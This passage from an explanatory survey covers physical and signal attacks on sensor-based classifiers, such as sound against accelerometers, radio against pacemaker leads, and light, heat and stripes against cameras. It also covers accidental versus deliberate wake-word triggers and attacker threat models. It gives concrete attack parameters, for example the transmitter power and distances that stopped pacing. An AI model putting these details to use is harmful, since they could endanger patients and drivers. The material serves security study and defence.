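- **Clipping.** If the signal is too large for the amplifier, the amplifier cuts off the peaks. It may cut more from one side than from the other, so the average is no longer zero. The filter then passes that average as if it were real movement.
- **Aliasing.** If the filter lets the vibration through, the converter can misread it. A 4,500 Hz vibration sampled 1,500 times a second completes exactly three cycles between samples, so every sample has the same value and the vibration looks constant.

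By varying the tone, the attacker can then shape the false reading. The researchers made several sensors output a graph that spelled "WALNUT".

Researchers tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers by playing sound at about 110 decibels from an ordinary tweeter 10 centimetres away. Thirteen were vulnerable through clipping and 15 through aliasing. Only three, all made for cars, had neither flaw. Clipping let an attacker control a sensor indefinitely. Aliasing gave control for only a second or two on the digital sensors, whose sampling was slightly irregular, but for up to 30 seconds on some others.

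Two demonstrations involved whole products. In one, a $5 speaker added false steps to a Fitbit at a rate of 3,000 an hour. In the other, a music file played on a phone's own speaker controlled the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car. Most of the frequencies at which accelerometers resonate are audible, so a person nearby would probably hear the attack, but a victim who had chosen to play the music might not suspect it.

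### Radio waves in the leads of a heart device

Any wire can act as an antenna, including the leads that connect a pacemaker to the heart. The heart's signal is so weak that even slight interference can swamp it. A pacemaker withholds its pulses when it detects a natural heartbeat, so a false heartbeat signal can stop it from pacing.

The devices' filters block most radio signals but have to let through the low frequencies of a heartbeat. An attacker who transmits at those frequencies needs more power, because circuits pick them up poorly. Foo Kune and colleagues used an amplifier of about 10 watts and a simple wire antenna on the Adapta pacemaker and three defibrillators that can also pace the heart. The table gives the median of the greatest distances at which they stopped the pacing.

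| Device | Leads in open air | Only the lead tips in salt water | Inside a synthetic human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta | 1.40 m | 3 cm | not tested |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | not tested | not tested |
| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | not tested | not tested |

The researchers could not stop the pacing on any of the four devices when they fully submerged each one and its leads in salt water, which imitates body tissue. False shocks were even harder to cause. Only the InSync Sentry delivered one, with the transmitter 1.67 metres away in open air, but not in salt water. The open-air distances are therefore a poor measure of the danger to a patient. The 8-centimetre result is more relevant, but it comes from two trials, and a stronger transmitter might reach further.

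Electrocardiographs are more exposed than implanted devices because their leads are outside the body. Researchers connected one to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation and placed an antenna within 5 centimetres of two loose leads. The machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. In a hospital, this would be a false reject, because the machine would have missed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

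Microphones often lack the filters that heart devices have. Researchers used a radio signal of less than a tenth of a watt to induce speech and music in headsets and webcams 1 to 2 metres away. The circuits recovered the sound because their output includes a term proportional to the square of the input. DolphinAttack later exploited the same term with ultrasound.

### Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures

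The four attacks above deceive the sensor or the analogue circuits connected to it. Three studies from 2026 mainly exploit the algorithms that then turn raw readings into a picture or a distance for the classifier.

Many cameras photograph a scene several times in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge the results. The merging algorithm assumes that the lighting stays the same. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a flashing lamp, which adds more light to some exposures than to others and can even make the merged picture darker.

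The researchers aimed a 2-watt lamp at seven cameras from 2 metres away in a dim room. For comparison, they also used steady light of the same measured strength and flashes at random frequencies. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than in each comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
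| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (does not merge exposures) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These figures can make the attack look stronger than it is, because both comparisons brighten the room. Median brightness on the Wyze, a home security camera, was 68.2 under steady light, 11.2 with no lamp and 9.0 under attack. The attack still had a practical effect, since the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials and in none of the 20 comparison trials. Some of the darkening may also be unrelated to merging exposures, because the Raspberry Pi HQ, which took single exposures, lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames.

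Range and daylight limit the attack. In simulations with a 12-watt lamp, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8% even at close range. The team also tested the attack from 3 metres away on a parked car with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing the car's planned path. The researchers did not determine which part of the system was responsible, and they did not measure a classifier's error rate.

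The fault lies in how the exposures are merged, so the researchers tried to correct it at that step. In their own image-processing software, discarding the inconsistent exposure before merging reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%.

### Heat lamps against thermal cameras

Some cars and drones carry thermal cameras to find people in darkness or fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a $20 ceramic heat lamp for reptiles can exploit three weaknesses in these cameras.

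One weakness is in equalisation, which compresses the camera's thousands of heat levels into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. In its simplest form, apart from a constant scaling factor, the calculation is:

brightness = 255 × (I − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A thermal camera can set a pixel's brightness by subtracting the lowest heat reading in the scene from the pixel's own reading, dividing by the range of readings, and multiplying by 255. Suppose the readings run from 1,000 to 4,000 and a pedestrian reads 3,000. The pedestrian's brightness is then 255 × 2,000/3,000 = 170. If a lamp raises the highest reading to 21,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 255 × 2,000/20,000, or about 26, and the pedestrian nearly disappears into the background. With a real lamp, researchers measured a drop of up to 91% at 3 metres and a drop of 50% at 20 metres.

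Better cameras use a method that normally prevents this, but it reverts to the simple formula when no heat level is common enough in the picture. With one typical setting, this happened with 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public collections. The researchers then added a simulated lamp to thermal road images. At 150°C, the lamp reduced three detectors' average precision for pedestrians (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.35, 0.30 and 0.73 to below 0.1. One of the three, YOLOv8, also failed eventually, but it deteriorated more gradually as the lamp got hotter, perhaps because its training had included images with altered contrast.

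Calibration is also vulnerable. Every few minutes, the camera estimates how much each pixel has drifted and subtracts the error from later images. If a lamp is in view at the time, the camera subtracts too much in that part of the picture. Once the lamp is gone, a dark shape remains until the next calibration. An attacker can give the shape a human outline by putting cut foil in front of the lamp, so the camera may show a false pedestrian minutes after the attack has ended.

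The remaining weakness is in the lens, where heat reflects and forms a second image on the opposite side of the picture. In ordinary cameras such reflections usually take the shape of the aperture, but in thermal cameras they keep the shape of the heat source. This part of the attack exploits the sensor's optics, while the other two exploit the processing that follows.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attack made the detectors miss up to 100% of pedestrians and created false obstacles with a success rate of up to 91%. Both figures are the attack's best results. Adding an ordinary camera may not help much at night. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* points out that a system that relies on thermal detections in the dark can let a false one dominate.

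### Stripes that upset stereo depth estimates

A stereo camera estimates distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how many pixels it has shifted from one to the other. The nearer the point, the larger the shift:

distance = f × b / d

In this formula, f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses, and d is the shift. Suppose f × b is 200. A shift of 10 pixels then means that the object is 20 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, however, a shift of 20 pixels matches equally well, and the software may place the object at 10 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as:

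C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

C measures how badly pixel x in one image matches a pixel in the other, s is the spacing of the stripes, and n is any whole number.

Sara Rampazzi of the University of Florida, who also worked on the laser and heat-lamp studies, led a team that tested this weakness on several sensors, algorithms and AI models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous car's perception system then estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates or distances. It reports that the same error can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a striped fence.

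A small patch of plain stripes may not be enough to mislead a system that estimates distance. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a simple repeated pattern on a surface 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patches much more effective.

The two lenses record the stripes accurately, so the attack exploits the matching algorithm. It falls between changing the object and changing the measurement, because somebody has to paint or project the pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes something closer to an ordinary adversarial example, a camouflage texture optimised against stereo models to blend an object into its background. Stripes need no such optimisation, because any software that compares the two images can find several plausible matches for them. Rampazzi's team therefore changed the matching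 software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more striped images.

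## Accidental and malicious misclassification

A striped fence and a pattern that someone projects onto a car can cause the same error in a stereo camera, but only the projection is an attack. The distinction matters because a company that makes accidental errors rarer may still leave enough for an attacker to find and repeat. Investigators who mistake an attack for an accident may also fix the wrong thing.

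### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by whether somebody meant to cause them. An intentional failure occurs because an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example to get a wrong answer or steal the model. A failure is unintentional when the system itself produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary, and Microsoft added the scheme to its software development process.

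The team lists 11 intentional failures, including evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model theft, and six unintentional ones. Two of the six concern systems that learn by trial and error. The other four, which can affect any classifier, are distribution shift, ordinary corruption of the input (such as noise, fog or a tilted camera), natural adversarial examples and incomplete testing. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, which people find by searching through large numbers of ordinary inputs. The team illustrates incomplete testing with a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is more likely than an attack with stickers but easier for a designer to forget.

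"Formally correct" better describes a cleaning robot that earns its reward for moving a box but breaks a vase on the way than a speaker that wakes to the wrong word. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how to govern machine learning, makes a similar division that fits classifiers more easily. It separates accidental failures, caused by unusual data or by data that changes over time, from those that an adversary induces.

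Unauthorised access cannot be the test for telling malicious misclassification from accidental misclassification. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of their 11 intentional failures, including evasion and poisoning, break no traditional rule about access, because the attacker submits an input as any other user would. Software that looks for break-ins would therefore not detect these attacks.

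### Intent, design and knowledge

An attack may differ from an accident because someone intended the result, designed the input, or knew how the model behaves. Most laboratory attacks meet all three conditions, so cases that meet only one or two are more useful for deciding which conditions matter.

In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a 15-second advert in which an actor said "Okay Google" and asked what the Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers near a television responded by reading aloud from Wikipedia's article on the Whopper, where Burger King had recently put advertising copy. Google soon blocked the advert, but Burger King aired slightly altered versions the same evening, and they also worked. *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017) called this hacking, while *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017) called it outrageous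 but not illegal.

Strictly speaking, the smart speakers classified the audio correctly, because somebody had said the wake phrase. The wake-word detector was designed to recognise the phrase and could not check whether the person who said it was in the room. An attacker can therefore misuse a classifier that gives the right answer, as the laser attacks on smart speakers also showed.

Google's own Super Bowl advert had earlier woken people's speakers, apparently by accident, according to Price. In another accident, San Diego television presenter Jim Patton was commenting on a six-year-old's unplanned purchase when he said, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Some viewers' Echo speakers reportedly woke and tried to order a dollhouse too (BBC, *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*).

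Misclassifying a naturally confusing object can also be an accident or the result of an attack. In the invented drone example, a shed with a flat roof scored 0.58 for "truck", so a drone with a low threshold would report it. The error is an accident if a farmer built the shed to store hay, but the result of an attack if soldiers put up identical sheds to draw attention away from their trucks, even though the drone's camera might record exactly the same picture in both cases.

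People can find confusing inputs without seeing inside the model. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices to a set of smart speakers and recorded 826 false accepts. They then used the results to predict which other words and phrases would wake a speaker, by counting the changes needed to turn the sounds of one phrase into those of another:

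distance = (1.46 × S + 1.30 × D + 0.24 × I) / N

S is the number of sounds replaced, D the number deleted, I the number inserted and N the total number of sounds. The weights suggest that an extra sound matters much less than a wrong or missing one. The full version also gives some replacements less weight than others, since a vowel can pass for another vowel more easily than for a consonant. In a test on wake words that were not used in the fitting, 32 of the 100 words nearest to "Computer" woke the Echo. Among phrases taken from transcripts of real dinner parties, devices accepted "my cereal" as "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" as "Amazon".

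An attacker may also exploit errors that a classifier already makes. The truck in deep shade scored only 0.44, so a driver who knew about this weakness could park in the shade without altering the truck. Researchers have demonstrated a comparable attack on Alexa, called skill squatting. They found app names that Amazon's speech recogniser often transcribed wrongly and registered apps under the wrong transcriptions. A user who asked for the real app could then get the attacker's.

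| Case | Did somebody want this result? | Did somebody design the input to cause it? | What did they know about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King's advert | Yes | Yes | The wake phrase |
| Google's own advert | Apparently not | Apparently not | Everything, as its maker |
| The presenter's remark | No | No | Nothing relevant |
| "My cereal", said at breakfast | No | No | Nothing |
| "My cereal", played by an intruder | Yes | No, only chose it | Which phrases it confuses |
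| Skill squatting | Yes | No, the user spoke normally | Which names it mishears |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Yes | Yes | Everything |

Intent is the only property in the table that separates the attacks from the accidents in every row, and the only one that a sensor cannot record. Design distinguishes one type of attack from another, and knowledge mostly affects how hard an attack is. "Malicious" is a strong word for an advert, and researchers who put stickers on a stop sign mean no harm, but the same methods would work for someone who meant harm.

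### Accidents in the home

Schönherr and colleagues tested how often smart speakers activate by accident. They put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor to each one's indicator lamp to record when it activated. They played 13 days of English television, news and recorded speech, all of it twice, and replayed each suspect passage ten times. Two reviewers then removed every case in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

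"Hey Siri" had 8 accidental triggers, Google's wake phrases had 16, "Alexa" had 99 and Microsoft's "Cortana" had 197. Most were similar-sounding words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "a city" for "Hey Siri" and "Montana" for "Cortana". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered "Alexa", although six hours of environmental noise triggered none of the wake words. Some errors appeared only in certain languages. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, can be mistaken for "Amazon".

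The team also took control of an Echo's software and read its thresholds for accepting a wake word. The speaker normally required a score above 0.57, but lowered the threshold to 0.43 while playing music or during a call, presumably because background sound makes genuine requests score lower. A false phrase that scored between the two thresholds could therefore wake it during a song but not in silence.

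Amazon checks for the wake word a second time in the cloud, which shortens accidental uploads but doesn't prevent them. The Echo had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound by the time the cloud model rejected a false trigger, and the upload could last ten seconds or more if the cloud model accepted it. Amazon's cloud model accepted about half of the accidental triggers, while Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197.

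Such errors have been expensive for manufacturers. Apple's $95 million settlement covers device owners whose private communications Apple obtained through "an unintended Siri activation" between September 2014 and the end of 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc*, 2025). The judge first gave final approval on September 4, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod*, 2025). Owners could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing (Courthouse News, *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case*, 2025).

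Google's $68 million settlement received final approval on October 13, 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 1.49 million claims, with expected payments of roughly $18 to $56 for people who bought devices and $2 to $10 for people whom the devices recorded. No outside attacker was involved, but the plaintiffs alleged that some activations were deliberate, because the devices could start recording to collect data for improving speech recognition. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement avoided a trial that might have decided whether any activations were deliberate.

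### Accidents in hospitals and early-warning systems

Bedside monitors had a serious problem with false alarms long before hospitals used neural networks. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors, which followed rules written by engineers, produced more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent. Experts examined 12,671 of the arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

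Many causes of the false alarms lay in the patients' own heart signals. Some patients' heartbeats produced only a weak signal in some of the electrodes, so the monitor undercounted them. Other patients had a pacemaker or a conduction fault that widened the electrical spike of each beat, and the monitor mistook these beats for a dangerous rhythm. These false alarms are likely to recur for as long as the patient stays connected, so repeated errors of the same kind are poor evidence of an attack.

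The best-known military false accept also came from a system that did not use machine learning. On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds towards the satellites' sensors at an unusual angle, and the software classified it as rocket exhaust.

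The sensors had recorded real light, so the error could have occurred with all the equipment working. Petrov relied on knowledge the classifier lacked about how a country would start a nuclear war. A confidence score could not have supplied that knowledge, and the system reportedly gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

### Rare errors on many devices

Accidents become common when enough devices run the same model. Suppose ten million speakers each make one decision a second, and the chance of a false accept is one in a million:

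10,000,000 × 86,400 × 0.000001 = 864,000 false accepts a day

Each owner would notice an error only about once every 12 days. At one false alarm per device per week, the same ten million speakers would produce about 1.4 million a day. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* sets a cap of half a false alarm per hour. At that rate, the speakers would produce 120 million a day if people talked near every device all day.

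The calculation gives the right average even if the errors are not independent, but a single broadcast can cause thousands of them in one second. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon's servers limit the damage by detecting when many Echo speakers wake to the same sound at once and telling them to stop. Each Echo they examined also stored a database of 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are short summaries of known recordings such as Amazon's own adverts, so that it could ignore those recordings. The device sometimes reported a match for an advert that was not in the database.

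### Whether both kinds share a cause

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same weakness. They reason that if a classifier gets even a few images wrong when random noise is added, there must be a misclassified image very close to the original that an attacker could find.

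Their argument is simplest for a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Suppose each number in an image receives independent random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The noise pushes the image in every direction at once, but only the part that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, no matter how many numbers the image contains. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if 1% of noisy copies are misclassified:

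distance from the original image to the nearest error = 2.33s

The total length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the number of values in the input, n:

typical length of the noise = s × √n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so typical noise has length 388s.

| Input | Values | Nearest error | Typical noise | Noise length ÷ error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
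| Three numbers | 3 | 2.33s | 1.7s | 0.7 |
| Cinotti's heartbeat intervals | 100 | 2.33s | 10s | 4 |
| Small colour image, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 2.33s | 55s | 24 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 2.33s | 388s | 167 |

On the largest image, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change 1/167 as long as the noise that causes an error 1% of the time. Spread evenly over the image, this change would alter each value by 0.006s.

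Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far several of them departed from this prediction. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies and then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most distances were close to the prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

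The paper also uses an established theorem that applies to a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 2.33s of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. No boundary shape keeps the errors farther away than a flat one does. The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean original, which could in principle be farther from any error. That exception may not help a camera at dusk, because its pictures are already noisy, though real sensor noise only roughly follows the bell curve that the theorem assumes.

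Training results partly support the idea that errors in random noise and errors under attack share a cause. Adversarial training made the networks more accurate in random noise, and training on random noise made them somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that attackers had already defeated also failed to improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing new defences in noise, which also takes much less effort than a thorough search for attacks.

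But protection against one kind of error does not always extend to another. The adversarially trained network was only 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, against 85% for an ordinary one, and it did much worse than the ordinary one on foggy images. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits resisted small deliberate changes but was no better at handling random noise than before. Ford and colleagues attribute this exception to the network's decision boundary, which was far from flat.

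Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a reason to doubt that attacks resemble everyday mistakes. They built a visual task with a known boundary between the categories and unlimited training data. The network's ordinary errors lay close to that boundary, where people also found the images difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted attacks to images that could occur in the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were near the boundary.

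The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because Ford and colleagues studied errors in noisy images, while Kindermans and Staats compared attacks with errors in clean ones. Images covered in random static also differ from the normal training data, and Kindermans and Staats found that training with such noise reduced adversarial errors by a similar amount. The evidence therefore supports a shared cause for adversarial examples and errors in noise, but not for every accident. For example, when a speaker mistakes "a city" for "Hey Siri", it makes an error that a person across a noisy room might also make.

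The argument also does not cover attacks in which the classifier is right about its input, such as Burger King's advert or a recording of a real patient's arrhythmia fed into a defibrillator's leads. Even when an accident and an attack have the same cause, their risks differ. Accidents depend on the conditions in which people use the device, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data, but an attacker can produce the same rare error on demand. A heart monitor that waits for five abnormal beats in a row avoids most accidental alarms, but an attacker who can fake one beat can probably fake five. An attacker can also respond quickly to a fix, as Burger King did by altering its adverts, whereas an accidental trigger such as a car horn does not adapt.

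### Telling an attack from an accident

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat attribution, which means tracing a failure to whoever is responsible for it, as a condition for holding people accountable. The classifier's input often does not contain enough information to do this. In the slices of image space that Ford and colleagues plotted, a deliberate error differed from other nearby errors only in how close it was to the clean image. A drone or a doorbell camera never receives the clean image, so it cannot measure that distance.

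Some attacks leave traces, such as unusual frequencies in speech recovered from ultrasound. But when attacks are rare, even a good test for these traces can flag more accidents than attacks. Suppose a company collects 10,000 errors from its devices, of which 10 are attacks. A test that correctly flags 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of accidents would flag 9 attacks and about 100 accidents.

| | Total | Flagged as attacks |
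|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 |
| Accidents | 9,990 | about 100 |
| All errors | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged errors are attacks, so about 8% of the test's alarms are correct. That share is much lower when attacks are rarer. If 10 of the 864,000 daily errors in the earlier example were attacks, the test would flag about 8,650 errors a day, and roughly one in a thousand of those would be an attack. For half of the alarms in the original example to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand accidental errors.

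A second test can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two such tests with the same error rates would both flag about eight of the 10 attacks and only about one of the 9,990 accidents, so nearly nine in ten of these joint alarms would be right. But an odd accident that confuses one test may well confuse the other. Evidence from outside the signal, such as a sticker on the sign, a lamp beside the road, or a recording of the advert that was playing, is more likely to be independent. Amazon's search for simultaneous activations can identify a common source but cannot show whether the activations were deliberate, because an advert that said "Alexa" on purpose could produce the same peak as the San Diego presenter's remark.

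False rejects are harder to investigate because many devices, like Cinotti's heart monitor, keep no record of them. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues studied uploaded no sound when a phrase scored below the threshold. A company that counts attacks using only its recorded errors will therefore miss many that made a device overlook something.

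## What an attacker can reach, know and spend

Engineers can seldom tell from a sensor reading whether someone manipulated it, so they have to decide in advance which attackers a device should withstand. They describe those attackers' goals, access, knowledge and budget in a threat model. The goal is the wrong answer the attacker wants from the classifier. Access covers everything the attacker can reach, from the scene in front of a camera to the chip inside it. Knowledge ranges from the brand name on the case to every weight in the model. The budget is the time, money and equipment the attacker is willing to use.

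Attacks can differ in the access and knowledge they require. The laser attack on smart speakers needs a clear view of the microphone but no knowledge of the model. The stop-sign stickers required only brief access to the sign, but designing them took full knowledge of the model. Keeping the model's weights secret would therefore make the stickers harder to design but would not hinder the laser attack.

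### Four attacker profiles

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory sort attackers of edge devices by the access they have. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example with a home camera |
|---|---|---|
| Input and query access | Choose what the sensor receives and watch the device's normal outputs | Walk past in different clothes and see when the light comes on |
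| Software control | Control an app, driver or operating system outside the device's protected area | Run malicious software on the camera |
| Device capture | Read a device's storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or emissions, and cause some faults | Buy the same camera and copy its memory |
| Laboratory access | Also open the chip's packaging and probe its circuits | Take the chip to a specialist laboratory |

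The table ranks attackers only roughly by capability, and an attacker further down cannot always do everything that those above can. For example, many chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the operating system cannot read. Someone who steals the device does not automatically control that area, yet attackers have sometimes broken into one with software alone. The published attacks CLKSCREW and Plundervolt did so by misusing the processor's power-management controls to cause faults.

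An attacker's access also depends on location. A hacker abroad who controls a doorbell's software cannot put a patch on a visitor's coat. A burglar who buys an identical doorbell can examine it at home but still has only input access to the victim's doorbell.

Oesch and colleagues treat dishonest suppliers and stolen signing keys (the secret codes that prove an update is genuine) as scenarios separate from the four profiles. The supplier in the earlier drone example, who trained the detector to miss trucks with an orange square, therefore fits none of the four.

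### Why a security claim needs a budget

According to Oesch and colleagues, a meaningful security claim includes the number of queries or physical measurements the attacker can make, the time and equipment they have, and the number of devices they have captured. Two experiments that recovered a model's weights from a chip's physical emissions show how much these numbers can vary.

*BlackJack* (2023) describes an attack on a simple ARM processor running a tiny network with 32 inputs, ten hidden neurons and five outputs. One hundred recordings of the chip's power use were enough to recover every weight. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports a similar attack using electromagnetic emissions from the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer often used to run neural networks. Collecting the recordings took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the number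 of recordings for this attack at about 15 million, 150,000 times as many as for the ARM chip. The attacker also had to know the architecture of the network and feed inputs to it.

The Jetson's more complex processor is a more likely reason for the difference than the size of the network. The *BlackJack* attack recovers each weight separately, so a larger network of the same kind should not need more recordings. A company that tested the Jetson with only a million recordings might wrongly conclude that its weights were safe.

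The number of captured devices matters most when a company gives each device a slightly different model, because each extra capture probably helps the attacker find weaknesses that the models share. A claim that a monitor protects its model is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker's resources and goal. A testable version might be that nobody with two captured monitors, 10,000 queries, a month and $20,000 of equipment can recover the weights.

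Device capture also weakens the common assumption that attackers don't know a model's parameters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their models' parameters closely. This argument is more convincing for a model on a company's server than for one inside a product that anyone can buy.

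### The NIST taxonomy and DARPA's attack points

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), sorts attacks on classifiers and similar models by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack occurs during training or use.

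An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extract private information, such as the training data or the model. One action can serve two of these goals. A false accept on Cinotti's heart monitor is a wrong answer that also switches on the cellular modem, so repeated false accepts could drain the battery.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code, and the inputs during use, which NIST calls "testing data". The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. A backdoor attack through the training data requires two capabilities at different times. Someone must corrupt the training data, and someone must later add the trigger to an input, for example by painting an orange square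 on a truck.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, with grey-box attacks between the white-box and black-box extremes. The Jetson attack began as a grey-box attack because the attacker knew the model's architecture but not its weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and uses white-box attacks mainly to test how a system would perform in the worst case.

The 2025 edition is the latest final version. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, which is open for comment until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, so the 2025 edition is probably still more useful to makers of doorbells and heart monitors.

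Conventional hacking, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies, can expose an AI camera without attacking its model. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada, which had failed to take basic precautions such as using unique, complex passwords.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) counts conventional hacking and radio interference as attacks on AI when they affect a system's AI. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presents a DARPA programme to build a red team, a group that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. One chart marks eight points of attack along the path that data takes from the sensors, through storage and training, to the model in use. The documents do not map their categories onto one another's, so the last two columns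 below are approximate.

| Attack point on DARPA's chart | Closest NIST capability | Closest Oak Ridge profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the surroundings to poison training data | Training data control | None |
| 2. Manipulate the sensors | Testing data control | Input and query access |
| 3. Corrupt the feed from the sensors to the data store | Training data control | None |
| 4. Enter the database to poison data | Training data control | None |
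| 5. Alter the model directly | Model control | None |
| 6. Degrade the data that reaches the finished model | Testing data control | Software control |
| 7. Probe the model to copy it or recreate its training data | Query access | Input and query access |
| 8. Show the model a backdoor trigger or adversarial patch | Testing data control | Input and query access |

Half of these attacks can happen before the drone's model is finished. A manufacturer that considered only enemies near the front line would overlook them.

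SABER's score for its red team takes account of what an attack costs:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and money the attack took, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. In an exercise with a driverless ground vehicle, performance means average speed.

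Suppose a cheap attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5, T = 0.1, C = 0.1) and an expensive one cuts it by 90% (P = 0.1, T = 0.9, C = 0.8). With equal weights, the cheap attack scores 4.3 and the expensive one 1.7. If performance gets 80% of the weight and time and money get 10% each, the cheap attack scores 2.4 and the expensive one 4.0. Attackers with different priorities, such as a thief and an army, could therefore reasonably choose different attacks on the same machine.

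### Why real attackers seldom need invisible changes

Many laboratory attacks allow only tiny changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. They divided attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker can submit | Example |
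|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email that still has to advertise something |
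| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

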